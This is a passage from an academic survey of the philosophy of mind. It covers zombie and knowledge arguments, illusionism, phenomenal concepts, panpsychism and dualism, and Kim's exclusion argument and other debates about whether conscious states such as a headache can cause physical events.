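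The zombie story itself gives illusionists an argument. The cook's zombie copy insists that no physical account could capture what her pain is like. She has no such pain, so physical processes in her brain must fully explain why she says this. The same processes occur in the real cook's brain. If they also explain why the real cook says it, she would have said it whether or not it was true. People usually lose confidence in a belief when they learn that they would hold it even if it were false. For example, a man who learns that his medicine makes people feel watched has less reason to think that someone is watching him.

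Chalmers grants that an explanation of this kind would remove other people's reasons for thinking that the cook has experiences. But he denies that it would remove her own, because her evidence is the pain itself and not what she says about it. He also thinks the pain is part of her belief about it, so her zombie copy does not share the belief. This reply is consistent but will not convince an illusionist, because it assumes she has the sort of pain that illusionists deny.

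A faulty fuel gauge misrepresents how much petrol there is without feeling anything, and illusionists think a brain could misrepresent itself in the same way. This weakens another objection to illusionism, that experience could not be an illusion because an illusion is itself an experience. Illusionists still need to explain why this misrepresentation is so much harder to doubt than others. The cook would find it much harder to believe that her burn only seems to hurt than to believe that a stick in water only looks bent.

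Illusionists usually think the physical facts entail a priori everything about how people act and what they believe about their own minds. But if illusionists are right, there are no facts about experience, in the disputed sense, for the physical facts to entail. Evolution would then have produced creatures that are convinced they have such experience but do not have it.

### Phenomenal concepts

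Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They think P necessitates Q, though nobody could deduce Q from P. Their best explanation is that people can think about the same state in two very different ways. A neuroscientist can think of the cook's pain as a pattern of firing neurons, while the cook can think of it by feeling it or remembering how it felt. Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, calls the cook's way of thinking a phenomenal concept. This concept includes no description of what pain does, so someone reasoning from the physical facts would have nothing in it to connect those facts to.

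On this view, Mary learns an old fact in a new form when she sees the tomato. Similarly, someone who knows that Cary Grant was born in Bristol may later learn that Archie Leach was born there. This may be news to her, but it is the same fact under a different name, because Cary Grant and Archie Leach were the same man.

Papineau thinks people feel that something is missing because, whatever theory they hold, they can't help thinking of pain and brain processes as two separate things. They therefore ask why brain processes give rise to pain. When chemists identified salt with sodium chloride, because the two always occurred together and had the same causes and effects, nobody went on to ask why sodium chloride gives rise to salt. Yet even scientists who reject dualism often write that the brain "generates" experience, as if the two were as distinct as fire and smoke. Anyone who fully believed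 that pain was a brain process would find zombies as puzzling as the idea of Marilyn Monroe existing without Norma Jean Baker.

The examples do not fully answer Chalmers. Early chemists did not deduce that salt is sodium chloride, but he claims only that someone who knew every physical fact could do so. Such a person could presumably also work out that Cary Grant was Archie Leach, by tracing one man's life and seeing what people called him, but pain would still be the exception. Papineau responds more convincingly to the demand for an explanation, since it makes no sense to ask why a thing accompanies itself. But this response works only if pain is a brain process, which is the point in dispute.

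Opponents also argue that pain cannot have a hidden physical nature, because feeling a pain reveals what pain is. Papineau replies that a person can be in a state without knowing everything about it. The cook can tell that her burn throbs, but Papineau sees no reason why she should be able to tell, by attending to the pain, whether it is made of firing neurons. It would be surprising if introspection, unlike any other source of information, revealed everything essential about its object.

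In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (2007), Chalmers tries to show that no explanation of this kind could succeed. Let C be the claim that people have phenomenal concepts with whatever features are meant to explain the gap. Either P without C is conceivable or it is not:

- If it is conceivable, then nobody can deduce C from the physical facts, and there is a new gap between P and C.
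- If it is not conceivable, then zombies have these concepts too. But the cook knows what pain is like and her zombie copy does not, so C cannot explain what is special about the cook's knowledge.

Katalin Balog answered in 2012 that physicalists can accept a gap between physical facts and phenomenal concepts. If a phenomenal concept of pain partly consists of pain, or of an image of it, then anyone who conceives of a creature with no experiences is also conceiving of one without such concepts. This gap is therefore the same as the gap between physical facts and experience, and has the same explanation. This is a reasonable defence, because physicalists of this kind need to show only that people would find the gap puzzling even if physicalism were true.

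However, the defence gives no reason to become a physicalist. Papineau relies mainly on the argument that physical causes already produce every effect we might attribute to a separate mind. Experiments on the brain cannot provide a reason by themselves. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two leading theories of consciousness in *Nature*. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. One theory predicted lasting synchronised activity at the back of the cortex, which the researchers did not find. The other predicted a burst of activity towards the front when an image disappeared, which they mostly did not find either. Tests like this can help to show which brain processes accompany experience. But a physicalist who thinks these processes are experiences would expect the same results as a dualist who thinks the right laws link the two.

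### Russellian monism and panpsychism

Russellian monists take up the possibility that the zombie argument leaves open, starting from an observation Bertrand Russell made in 1927. Physicists describe mass and charge by what they do, for example that mass makes objects resist acceleration, but do not describe what they are in themselves. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a bishop moves but not what it is made of.

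According to Russellian monists, what underlies mass and charge also accounts for experience. Panpsychist Russellian monists think it consists of very simple experiences, so that there is something it is like to be an electron. Others think it consists of properties that are not themselves experiences but together make up experiences in a brain, like Nagel's "protopsychic" properties. Someone who imagines a zombie may be imagining only the structure of a person's brain and leaving out what underlies it.

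Whether the physical facts then entail experience depends on what counts as physical. If the underlying properties count, the physical facts necessitate experience, and someone who understood those properties might be able to deduce the facts about experience. If only what physicists describe counts, the physical facts do not necessitate experience, and zombies are possible. Chalmers thinks this difference is mostly a matter of words.

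Clark objects that nobody has observed experience, or anything like it, in particles. The evidence so far suggests that experience occurs only with certain complicated processes. Panpsychists can reply that physicists could not have observed experience in particles, because they detect particles only by what the particles do. This reply explains the lack of evidence but gives no evidence that particles have experience, so the theory has to be judged by how well it accounts for human experience.

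Panpsychists face a serious difficulty called the combination problem, which William James illustrated in 1890. Suppose each of twelve people thinks of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand together, none of them thinks of the whole sentence, and there seems to be no additional mind that does. Similarly, a cook who drops a hot pan sees it, hears it hit the floor and feels her burn all at once. It is hard to understand how this single experience could consist of the separate experiences of countless particles.

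The combination problem also threatens the panpsychists' original argument. It seems conceivable that all the particles in the cook's brain have their simple experiences while she has none. By premise 2, this would be possible, so the particles' experiences would not necessitate hers. If panpsychists reply that people do not yet understand how experiences combine, physicalists could say the same about how neurons produce pain, and panpsychists could no longer treat the conceivability of zombies as decisive.

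This objection is weaker against Russellian monists who think the underlying properties are not experiences. Nobody knows what these properties are like, so nobody can clearly conceive of them without the cook's pain. But for the same reason, these monists cannot yet explain why she is in pain.

### Dualism and psychophysical laws

Dualists can accept the whole zombie argument. They hold that P entails Q neither a priori nor by metaphysical necessity, and that psychophysical laws connect the two. Those laws could have been different, but given them, an exact copy of the cook in our universe would certainly be in pain. Chalmers points out that physicists have added basic features to their theories before. When they could not explain electricity and magnetism mechanically in the nineteenth century, they accepted charge as basic, with laws of its own.

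Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, objects to dualists who think psychophysical laws are basic laws of nature, arguing that such laws would be nothing like the laws of charge. Suppose it were a basic law that anything with firing C-fibres is in pain. A firing nerve fibre involves an enormous number of particles and is not the sort of thing that appears in a basic law. Physicists could try to replace "firing C-fibres" with a list of all the particle arrangements that would count as firing. But the arrangements differ from person to person and from moment to moment, so the law would become that anything in arrangement 1, or arrangement 2, or arrangement 3, and so on almost without end, is in pain.

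Schaffer draws a comparison with a version of quantum mechanics in which particles behave differently when someone measures them. Many physicists and philosophers reject this version because they think "measurement" is too complicated a notion for a basic law. Chalmers is more sympathetic to it. He suggests that conscious observation might change how the particles behave, which would give experience a role in physics. He does not claim that quantum mechanics requires this.

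Dualists could propose laws that mention something simpler. Chalmers has suggested information, which both simple and complicated systems can carry, and some philosophers suggest that even particles have basic experiences. Schaffer calls such versions of dualism "wild" because they need further controversial claims, and the suggestion about particles also brings back the combination problem. His objection weakens the comparison with charge, which was supposed to make psychophysical laws seem like ordinary scientific laws. It does not refute dualism, because there might be basic laws unlike any that physicists have found.

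Swinburne has a similar complaint about long lists of laws, and concludes that God set up the connections. Schaffer instead thinks that brain states ground experiences, so the cook is in pain because of the state of her brain, and no extra law of nature is needed. He admits that this view has difficulties too. A dualist may ask why a principle connecting a brain state with pain is any less mysterious as a principle of grounding than as a law of nature. Schaffer has argued elsewhere that grounding principles connect simple things with complicated ones throughout nature, including hydrogen and oxygen with water. But if Chalmers is right that a perfect reasoner could deduce the facts about water, experience is still a special case.

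### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers who took part in a survey in 2020, about 23 per cent of those invited. On the mind, 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32.1 per cent non-physicalism. The question about zombies comes closer to the dispute about entailment:

| View of zombies | Share | Premise rejected |
|---|---|---|
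| Inconceivable | 16.4% | 1 |
| Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 36.5% | 2 |
| Metaphysically possible | 24.4% | Neither 1 nor 2 |
| Other | 24.2% | Unclear |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because some people gave more than one answer. Philosophers who think P necessitates Q but does not entail it a priori seem to be the largest group, although some of those in the second row may be Russellian monists.

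Fewer respondents answered a question about theories of consciousness. Of these, 33.0 per cent favoured functionalism, 22.0 per cent dualism, 13.3 per cent the view that experiences are identical with brain states, 7.6 per cent panpsychism and 4.5 per cent eliminativism, which is close to illusionism. Functionalists were about twice as common as people who find zombies inconceivable. Many functionalists therefore probably think that the right functions guarantee experience but that nobody could discover this by reasoning alone.

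Chalmers reported in 1996 that, in informal surveys, people who thought there was a further problem about experience outnumbered those who did not by two or three to one. In the 2020 survey the ratio was about two to one, with 62.4 per cent saying that there is such a problem and 29.8 per cent that there is not. The 62.4 per cent is too large a share to consist only of people who reject physicalism, so a fair number of physicalists must agree that explaining what the brain does leaves something puzzling.

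*Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2021) points out that panpsychism was not an option in the previous survey, in 2009. Only 2.0 per cent of those who answered another question in 2020 thought that any particles are conscious. Most of the philosophers who leaned towards panpsychism may therefore have had in mind something simpler than experience, or may not have been ready to say that an electron feels anything.

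## Whether conscious states can cause physical events

Granting that the cook has experiences does not settle whether they cause anything. Suppose she has a headache and reaches for the aspirin. Some brain state underlies the headache, and signals from it travel down her spinal cord and make her arm muscles contract. If that brain state is enough to move her hand, it is hard to see what the headache adds.

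The same problem arises for her decision to take one tablet rather than three, and for her memory of where she left the packet. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, points out that acting, perceiving, remembering and reasoning all seem to need mental causes, without which people could neither act nor know anything.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim argues that several claims, each of which looks reasonable, cannot all be true. Applied to the headache, they are:

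1. Efficacy: the headache causes the hand to reach for the aspirin.
2. Distinctness: the headache is not the same thing as the brain state beneath it.
3. Causal closure: if a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
4. No systematic overdetermination: physical events that already have a sufficient cause do not regularly have a second, separate one as well.

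The movement of the hand is a physical event. If the headache causes it, then by closure it also has a sufficient physical cause at the same time, presumably the brain state. If the headache and the brain state are distinct, the movement has two causes. The same would be true every time a headache made someone go to the medicine cabinet. The fourth claim rules this out, so at least one of the four claims must be false.

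Closure alone does not rule out the headache as a cause, because an event can have two sufficient causes. For example, two stones might hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. Such cases are rare, and most philosophers find it very implausible that every deliberate movement has two sufficient causes.

Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, gives another reason for the fourth claim. A full account of why the window broke has to mention both stones. Similarly, if a non-physical headache helped to move the hand, a full account of the movement would have to mention the headache, so the physical account would be incomplete. Ney concludes that closure already rules out a non-physical second cause. But this needs a stronger principle than the third claim above, because a sufficient physical cause guarantees the movement without ruling out other causes. Ney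 agrees that more needs to be said about this inference.

The main positions differ in which claim they give up:

| Position | Claim given up | The headache and the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | Distinctness | The headache is the brain state, so it moves the hand |
| Anomalous monism | Distinctness of events, but not of kinds | The headache is a physical event, though headaches match no physical kind |
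| Non-reductive physicalism | No overdetermination, where one cause necessitates the other | Both move the hand, without coincidence |
| Overdeterminist dualism | No overdetermination | Both move the hand |
| Interactionist dualism | Closure | The brain state is not enough without the headache |
| Epiphenomenalism | Efficacy | Only the brain state moves the hand |

Kim's own version also covers cases where one mental state seems to cause another. Suppose the headache makes the cook wish for relief. The wish depends on its own brain state, and once that state is present, the wish must be present too, whatever came before. Kim thinks the headache could produce the wish only by producing that brain state, which raises the same problem of competing mental and physical causes as before. If the headache does not cause the brain state, the headache and the wish are like two successive shadows of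 a moving car, which follow each other reliably although the first does not cause the second.

Some critics think the argument would also rule out ordinary causes such as storms. When a storm fells a tree, the moving air molecules are enough to fell it, so by the same reasoning the storm would cause nothing. Physicalists can answer that the storm is nothing over and above the molecules, since anyone who knew how all of them moved could work out that there was a storm. The zombie argument is meant to show that the headache is not related to the brain in this way, so the comparison helps only those who already reject that argument.

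### The evidence for causal closure

The first, third and fourth claims together imply that the headache is the brain state. This is the causal argument for physicalism, and scientific evidence is supposed to support its closure premise. Papineau's *Naturalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes how scientists' views about what can move matter changed over four centuries.

Mechanists in the early seventeenth century thought that bodies could move one another only by colliding, but Descartes' physics seemed to let minds affect bodies too. According to *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, a mind could have changed a particle's direction without changing its speed, and so without breaking Descartes' law that the total amount of motion stays the same. A one-kilogram ball rolling at two metres a second has the same amount of motion in his sense whether it goes east or north.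 Leibniz replaced this law with the conservation of momentum, which has a direction. If the ball turns from east to north, its eastward momentum falls from two units to zero, and some other body must gain those two units.

Newton's physics again allowed minds to affect matter, because it permitted many kinds of force, and his early followers included mental forces among them. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists accepted that energy is conserved. Mental forces were still possible, but they had to obey strict laws, because a force that arose spontaneously might increase the total energy. Twentieth-century physiologists then examined nerve cells in detail and found no effects that required special forces. In 1952, for instance, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed that sodium and potassium ions crossing the membrane could account for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre.

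Papineau uses this history to show that physicalism is not just a fashion. The best-known modern arguments for it date from the 1950s and 1960s, soon after scientists had stopped believing in mental forces. This timing supports his account of why philosophers changed their minds, but the case for closure still depends on the scientific results.

The conservation of energy is weaker evidence against separate mental causes than people often suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) notes that a mental kind of energy could exist and be conserved along with the rest. C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that a mind might redistribute the brain's energy without changing the total. The better argument is inductive, since scientists have explained many physical events, including events in nerve cells, and have never needed a separate mental cause.

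Interactionists reply that closure is assumed rather than observed. Papineau himself writes that scientists who study neural processes "take it as given" that the causes are electromagnetic and chemical. Experiments on a squid's nerve fibre in a dish do not test whether decisions affect neurons, and nobody has traced every event between a human headache and a reaching hand. Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1993 that closure should be rejected if it conflicts with successful everyday explanations, such as "she took an aspirin because her head hurt".

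The interactionists are right that closure goes beyond what anyone has observed, as most general scientific principles do. But the cook's nerve cells contain the same kinds of ions and channels that physiologists have studied elsewhere. An interactionist has to hold that when she has a headache, some of these cells behave differently from how physics and chemistry alone would make them behave. So far, interactionists have not shown where this happens.

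Quantum mechanics does not obviously help them. If some brain events happen by chance, closure can be restated as the claim that earlier physical events fix the chances of later ones. Suppose that, according to physics, a nerve ending has a 0.3 chance of releasing its chemical signal when an impulse arrives, but headaches raise the chance to 0.4. Over 1,000 impulses during headaches, it would release the signal about 400 times instead of 300, a difference far too large to be luck. Nobody has found such a discrepancy, but nobody can yet calculate these chances for a working human brain precisely enough to rule out a small one.

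Sean Carroll makes the stronger claim that quantum field theory already covers everything that could matter to a brain and that its equations leave no room for further influences, as Simpson explains in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics* (2024). On this view, if a headache had physical effects of its own, those equations would have to be wrong about ordinary matter. Simpson accepts that physics is causally closed but suggests that the universe as a whole has a mind, whose aims explain why the laws are as they are. That would give mind a place in physics, but it wouldn't explain how an individual cook's headache moves the cook's hand.

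The wording of the causal closure principle also matters. In *Causal closure principles and emergentism*, E. J. Lowe compares several versions and argues that a dualist can accept even strong ones. Suppose a brain event at nine o'clock causes a headache a second later, and the headache alone then causes the hand to move. The brain event is still a sufficient physical cause of the movement. Kim's version excludes this chain because it also requires a physical cause at the time of the headache. To support his version, physiologists must show that the physical chain has no gaps, not merely that it began with a physical event.

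Justin Tiehen raised a related worry in 2015. If everything is physical, closure follows trivially, so anyone who believes in closure only because of physicalism cannot use closure to argue for physicalism. Ney replies that the reasons for closure come from physics and physiology, so the argument is not circular. But Ney says philosophers still need a clearer account of how findings in those sciences support closure.

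### Identity theory and anomalous monism

Identity theorists have the simplest answer. They hold that the headache is the brain state, so the hand's movement has one cause that can be described in two ways. The usual objection is that an octopus might feel pain although its nervous system is very unlike a human one, so pain cannot be identical with one kind of brain state. Identity theorists can reply that pain is one physical state in humans and another in octopuses, but then "pain" no longer refers to a single kind of thing.

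Another worry is that a conscious state could cause a physical event without its conscious features making any difference. If a soprano shatters a glass by singing a high note, the pitch and loudness of the sound break the glass, and the meaning of the word she is singing is irrelevant. Similarly, the headache might move the hand through its electrical features alone, with its painfulness playing no part. David Robb, in *Power for the Mental as Such*, argues that the identity theory can avoid this problem, because a property that is both mental and physical does not have two separate natures. If painfulness really is an electrical feature of the brain, he is right, because painfulness then has whatever effects that feature has. But we would still need to understand how painfulness could be such a feature, which is the difficulty Levine and Chalmers raised.

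In *Mental Events* (1970), Donald Davidson argued that mental events are physical, without identifying kinds of mental state with kinds of physical state. He started from three principles: some mental events cause physical events, causes and effects always fall under strict laws, and no strict laws cover mental events as such. These seem to conflict, because if a headache makes a hand move, a strict law must connect the two events, yet no strict law mentions headaches. Davidson concluded that the law must be physical, and that the headache must have a physical description to which the law applies. He therefore held that every mental event with physical causes or effects is a physical event, a view he called anomalous monism.

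He denied that there are strict mental laws because we try to make sense of people when we say what they think. If the cook says she wants her headache to stop and then swallows an aspirin, we assume she believes that aspirin helps. Physicists don't need to find electrons reasonable. This argument is more convincing for her belief about aspirin than for the headache itself, which is neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

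Critics charge that anomalous monism makes mental properties seem causally irrelevant, because the headache moves the hand only by falling under a physical law. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer answered in 1987 that if the event had not been a headache, the cook would not have reached for the aspirin, and that this is enough to make its being a headache relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rejoinder that this statement may be true only because removing the headache would mean changing the brain state, which alone causes the movement. If one could keep every physical property of the event and remove only its being a headache, the strict physical law would still apply and the hand would still move.

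Davidson replied that events cause things, but not "in virtue of" any of their properties. To him, asking whether the event moved the hand as a headache or as a brain event is like asking whether it did so as described in English or in German. This answers the charge if "headache" is only a way of describing an event. But someone who thinks that hurting is a real feature of the event can still ask whether the hurting made any difference.

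### Yablo's proportional causes

Many physicalists want to say that a headache and the brain state underlying it are distinct, and that both cause the hand to move. They say that having two causes is not a problem when one necessitates the other. If a waiter treads on a cook's toe, both the waiter and his foot hurt her, but this is no coincidence because the foot is part of the waiter. When two children each throw a stone at a window, however, either stone could hit it without the other. If physicalism is true, the brain state could not have occurred without the headache, so the two are not independent as the stones are. Dualists cannot use this defence, because they think the brain state could have occurred without the headache.

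Stephen Yablo went further in 1992 and argued that the mental state is sometimes a better candidate for the cause than the physical one. He imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who is trained to peck only at red things and pecks at a scarlet target. The target's redness is "proportional" to the pecking because it includes what mattered and nothing more. Its being scarlet seems too specific to be the cause, since Sophie would have pecked at crimson too, and its being coloured seems too general, since she would have ignored a blue target.

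Yablo thinks mental states are related to brain states much as red is to scarlet. If one of the cook's nerve cells had fired a thousandth of a second later, her exact brain state would have been different, but she would still have had the headache and reached for the aspirin. The exact brain state is then too specific, like scarlet, and the headache is the proportional cause.

The pigeon example shows convincingly that a more specific cause does not always exclude a more general one, but less clearly that the specific claim is false. James Woodward's *Proportionality* (2021) discusses an objection from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose one quantity depends on another, and the values 3 and 22 both produce 6. If the value was in fact 3, it would be strange to deny that this caused the 6 because 22 would have done so too. Woodward concludes that proportionality comes in degrees. "Scarlet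 caused the pecking" is true but less informative, because it leaves out that other reds would have worked. By the same reasoning, the exact brain state still causes the cook's hand to move, and a physicalist must still explain why that state does not make the headache redundant.

The comparison with colour may also fail. Scarlet and crimson differ in colour, but two brain states that underlie the same kind of headache need not differ in how the headache feels. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) argues that on two common accounts of the mental, mental and physical properties do not have the relation Yablo needs. *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship* reverses his proposal by treating experiences as specific forms of more general physical properties, as scarlet is a specific form of red. This might fit the intuition that the physical facts leave open how things feel. But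 if the cook would have reached for the aspirin whichever specific feeling she had, proportionality would favour the general physical property over the feeling as the cause.

Even Yablo's original version does not show that the proportional cause is non-physical. A gas's temperature is more general than the exact motion of its molecules, but it is still their average kinetic energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* make the same point about desires, which may be identical with some general kind of brain state. The cook's hand might therefore move because of a broad pattern of activity that many exact brain states share. The pigeon example does not show whether the headache is this pattern or merely accompanies it.

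Proportionality also creates a problem for physicalists who rely on closure. If the headache, rather than the brain state, causes the hand to move, and the headache is not physical, then a physical event lacks a physical cause. Papineau suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that physicalists could instead rely on the principle that earlier physical events determine later ones by law, whether or not we call the earlier ones causes. This would still count against a separate mental influence, because earlier physical events would already determine the hand's movement.

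### Interventions on a headache

According to Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first, in the right sort of way, would change the second. Doctors test aspirin this way when they toss a coin to decide who gets it. The coin toss must affect recovery only through the aspirin. If the patients who got aspirin also got more sleep, nobody could tell which had helped.

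Christian List and Peter Menzies used a similar idea against Kim in 2009. On their account, a cause must make a difference, meaning that the effect occurs when the cause is present and would not have occurred otherwise. The headache passes this test if the cook would not have reached for the aspirin without it. Her exact brain state may fail, because without it she would probably have been in a very similar state and reached for the aspirin anyway. In that case, the mental cause excludes the physical one. If the effect were the exact path of her fingers, though, a slightly different brain state might have changed it, so the exact brain state might be the difference-maker. Kim's ban on a second cause would then hold in only some cases.

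Michael Baumgartner argued in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009) that the headache does not qualify as a cause under Woodward's own rules. Under those rules, a cause must be something on which a proper intervention is possible, and an intervention on the headache must affect the hand only through the headache. But nobody can remove a headache without changing the underlying brain state, which has its own influence on the hand. Every attempt to test the headache's effect is therefore like a trial in which the patients who get aspirin also get more sleep.

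Woodward responds by relaxing the rules for things that cannot vary separately. Nobody could heat a gas while keeping its molecules moving exactly as before, yet we still say that the heat burst the container. Demanding an experiment that is impossible in principle would be unreasonable. This is a good answer if the headache depends on the brain as temperature depends on molecules. But under the relaxed rules, an experiment would give the same results even if dualism were true and the headache did nothing, because a law of nature would still make the headache come and go with its brain state. Interventionism can therefore explain how a physicalist may count the headache as a cause, but it provides no way to detect whether the feeling has an influence of its own.

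Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, develop what they regard as the strongest interventionist version of the exclusion argument, then propose overcoming it with a probabilistic tie between mind and brain. If a brain state only made a headache very likely, the headache could in principle vary while the brain state stayed the same. Most physicalists would be reluctant to accept this, since it means that two physically identical people could differ in whether their heads hurt.

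Part of the disagreement is about what causation is. Kim thinks that a real cause must produce its effect, not merely make a difference to whether it happens. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, argues that the exclusion argument and its premises do not fit well with any systematic theory of causation. If so, Kim's opponents are entitled to ask for such a theory before they give up the view that a headache can have physical effects. But whichever theory of causation is right, a dualist who holds that the feeling is something in addition to the physical state still has to explain what it contributes.

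### Overdetermination and interaction

Some dualists accept closure and say that the headache and the brain state are each sufficient for the movement. Eugene Mills defended this view in 1996. It requires that the hand would have moved if the brain state had occurred without the headache, and also if the headache had occurred without the brain state. Closure supports the first claim, but the second is much harder to believe, because the headache would have to set off the right nerve cells without the activity that normally does so.

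Dualists have a fair answer to the complaint that it would be an incredible coincidence for a headache and a brain state both to cause the same hand movement. If psychophysical laws tie the headache to the brain state, those laws explain why the two occur together. But the headache would never be needed to move the hand, and nobody could observe its effect without the brain state. Papineau objects that there are no other examples in nature of effects that always have two independent causes. He makes a parallel objection to epiphenomenalism, which requires effects that never cause anything.

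Hedda Hassel Mørch and other Russellian monists can avoid both arrangements, because they think the headache is part of what the brain state is in itself, not a competing cause. But this view gives the headache a role in moving the hand only if they can solve the combination problem.

Interactionism has the advantage that the headache causes what it seems to cause. *In Defence of Interactionism* argues that dualists should prefer this view to epiphenomenalism, which conflicts with deeply held beliefs about motivation. Epiphenomenalism also implies that the cook's judgement that her head hurts would be equally justified whatever she felt, since the pain plays no part in producing it. These are good reasons for a dualist to hope that closure is false, but they are not evidence about what nerve cells do.

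Interactionists who believe in souls must also explain how a soul can act on a body. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul could push anything, since it has no surface and cannot touch a body. Physicists no longer think that all causes work by pushing, so her objection is now much weaker. A newer version concerns what connects a particular soul with a particular body. If two souls are exactly alike and neither is anywhere in space, it is unclear why one moves the cook's hand and the other her neighbour's. Property dualists avoid this problem because they hold that the headache belongs to the cook's own brain or body.

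Sophie Gibb has proposed that mental events work by "double prevention", or preventing something that would have prevented the effect. For example, a theft may succeed because an accomplice distracts the guard, even though he carries nothing out of the building. Similarly, a headache might block brain activity that would otherwise have stopped a hand from moving, without supplying any energy. Buckareff and Hawkins, in *Emergent Mental Properties are Not Just Double-Preventers*, object that mental events sometimes have nothing to block, and that the exclusion argument then applies as before.

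### Functional roles and the felt quality of pain

Functionalism seems to guarantee that mental states have effects, because it defines them partly by what they cause. A state that never made anyone wish for relief or reach for painkillers would not be a headache. Kim uses this idea to explain how mental states could be reduced to physical ones. Philosophers first define a mental state by its causes and effects, and scientists then find out which physical state plays that role in a given kind of creature. If a certain pattern of activity in the cortex plays it in humans, then a person's headache is an instance of that pattern and has all its effects.

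One objection is that the definition makes the causal claim empty. If "headache" meant only "whatever makes people reach for painkillers", it would be trivial to say that headaches make people reach for painkillers. Davidson pointed out in another context that a trivial description can still pick out a real cause. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is uninformative but true, and an investigator can then identify the cause as a lit match. Similarly, a functionalist who identifies the headache with the cortical activity can describe it without mentioning painkillers. Functionalists who identify the headache with the role itself cannot give this answer, because the role has no nature apart from its causes and effects.

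The more serious dispute is about whether the way an experience feels can have physical effects. Kim thinks that beliefs and desires can be defined by their roles, but that the felt quality of an experience cannot. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, he finds it conceivable that an itch could play the causal role of a pain. Someone might then have a state that made her groan, hold her head and reach for the aspirin, but that felt like an itch. If this is possible, defining pain by its role explains why something in her brain moves her hand, but not how the feeling could make any difference.

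A functionalist can deny that this is possible, because a state that felt like an itch would surely make her want to scratch, and a state that made her want only what people with headaches want would be a headache. This reply is persuasive about how feelings normally work. To refute Kim, however, the functionalist must show that the link between a feeling and its effects holds in every possible case, not just in creatures like us.

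Kim thinks that felt qualities keep some influence. According to the publisher's summary of his book, he argues that similarities and differences between experiences show up in behaviour, and so can be reduced to physical states. A driver who saw red where others see green, and vice versa, could still stop at the right traffic light because the two lights would look different to her. On Kim's view, the cook's headache can likewise help to move her hand because it differs from the state she is in when her head is clear. But the particular way it hurts, which is what people take aspirin to relieve, has no effects.

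## Why experience fits behaviour

If the particular way a pain hurts has no effects, as Kim concludes, it is surprising how well pains and pleasures suit the events that cause them. Burns, hunger and suffocation feel bad, while food, warmth and rest after hard work feel good.

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), took this pattern as evidence that feelings affect what animals do. He wrote that an animal that enjoyed suffocating would live only four or five minutes if its enjoyment made it put its head under water. Natural selection would therefore remove animals that enjoyed harmful things. But if feelings had no effects, he argued, burns might feel delightful and breathing might be agony.

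Drunkenness is an exception, since it harms people but many enjoy it. James replied that such exceptions are either not vital or not universal. He cited the physiologist Fick, who thought that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it from birth or be able to drink it safely.

James also noticed that people are most vividly conscious when they hesitate, for example before a dangerous leap, and barely conscious of what they do from habit. He compared a complicated brain to a set of dice, because it can do many things but is as likely to do something crazy as something sensible. He suggested that consciousness loads the dice in favour of sensible actions. This evidence is weaker, because hesitation may involve extra brain activity that produces both the vivid experience and the eventual choice.

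His evidence about pleasure and pain comes mostly from people, and *Consciousness at sea* (Mikhalevich, 2025) describes how hard it is to gather comparable data from other species.

### The epiphenomenalist reply

In 1978 Karl Popper gave a simpler version of the argument when he argued that the mind could not have evolved if it were useless. But useless traits can evolve alongside useful ones. In 1982 Frank Jackson gave the example of the polar bear's heavy coat. The weight does the bear no good, but natural selection favoured warm coats, and warm coats are heavy. An epiphenomenalist can say the same about pain: natural selection favoured a brain state that makes animals pull away from fire, and a law of nature links that brain state to pain.

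Mørch explains in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* (2017) that this answers Popper but not James. James asked why harmful things hurt rather than feel pleasant or neutral. The epiphenomenalist can explain why burns cause the brain state that makes animals withdraw, since animals without this reaction would have died. But natural selection acts on animals, not on the laws that link brain states to experiences, so it cannot explain why that state comes with pain rather than pleasure.

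### Psychophysical harmony

Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett call this kind of fit "psychophysical harmony". They begin *Psychophysical Harmony* by assuming dualism and causal closure, but later argue that the puzzle remains without either assumption. They describe two main forms of harmony.

In normative harmony, an experience gives someone a reason to do what the accompanying physical state makes her do. When a cook grabs a hot pan, her pain gives her a reason to let go, and the accompanying brain state makes her let go. Similarly, when she sees a round plate, her experience gives her a reason to believe that something round is in front of her, and her brain state makes her curve her hands to fit it. If different laws had linked brain states to experiences, she might have picked up the plate just as skilfully while seeming to see a triangle, or only static.

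Semantic harmony means that what people say about their experiences is true. A cook says that tomatoes look more like oranges than like lettuce, and to her they do. Suppose the laws linking brain states to experiences had given her a green experience when she looked at oranges and an orange one when she looked at lettuce. Her brain would have been the same, so she would have said the same thing, but she would have been wrong.

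Cutter and Crummett grant that some swaps of experience would not make people wrong. If tomatoes had always given everyone the experience we get from grass, "looks red" would plausibly have meant that experience. But the same reasoning does not apply to claims about which experiences resemble each other.

Saying that one brain process causes both the experience and the words also does not explain why the words fit the experience. Cutter and Crummett imagine a machine that prints "HIGH" whenever it makes a high noise and "LOUD" whenever it makes a loud one. A shared cause inside the machine would explain why each word always comes with the same noise, but not why the word correctly describes the noise.

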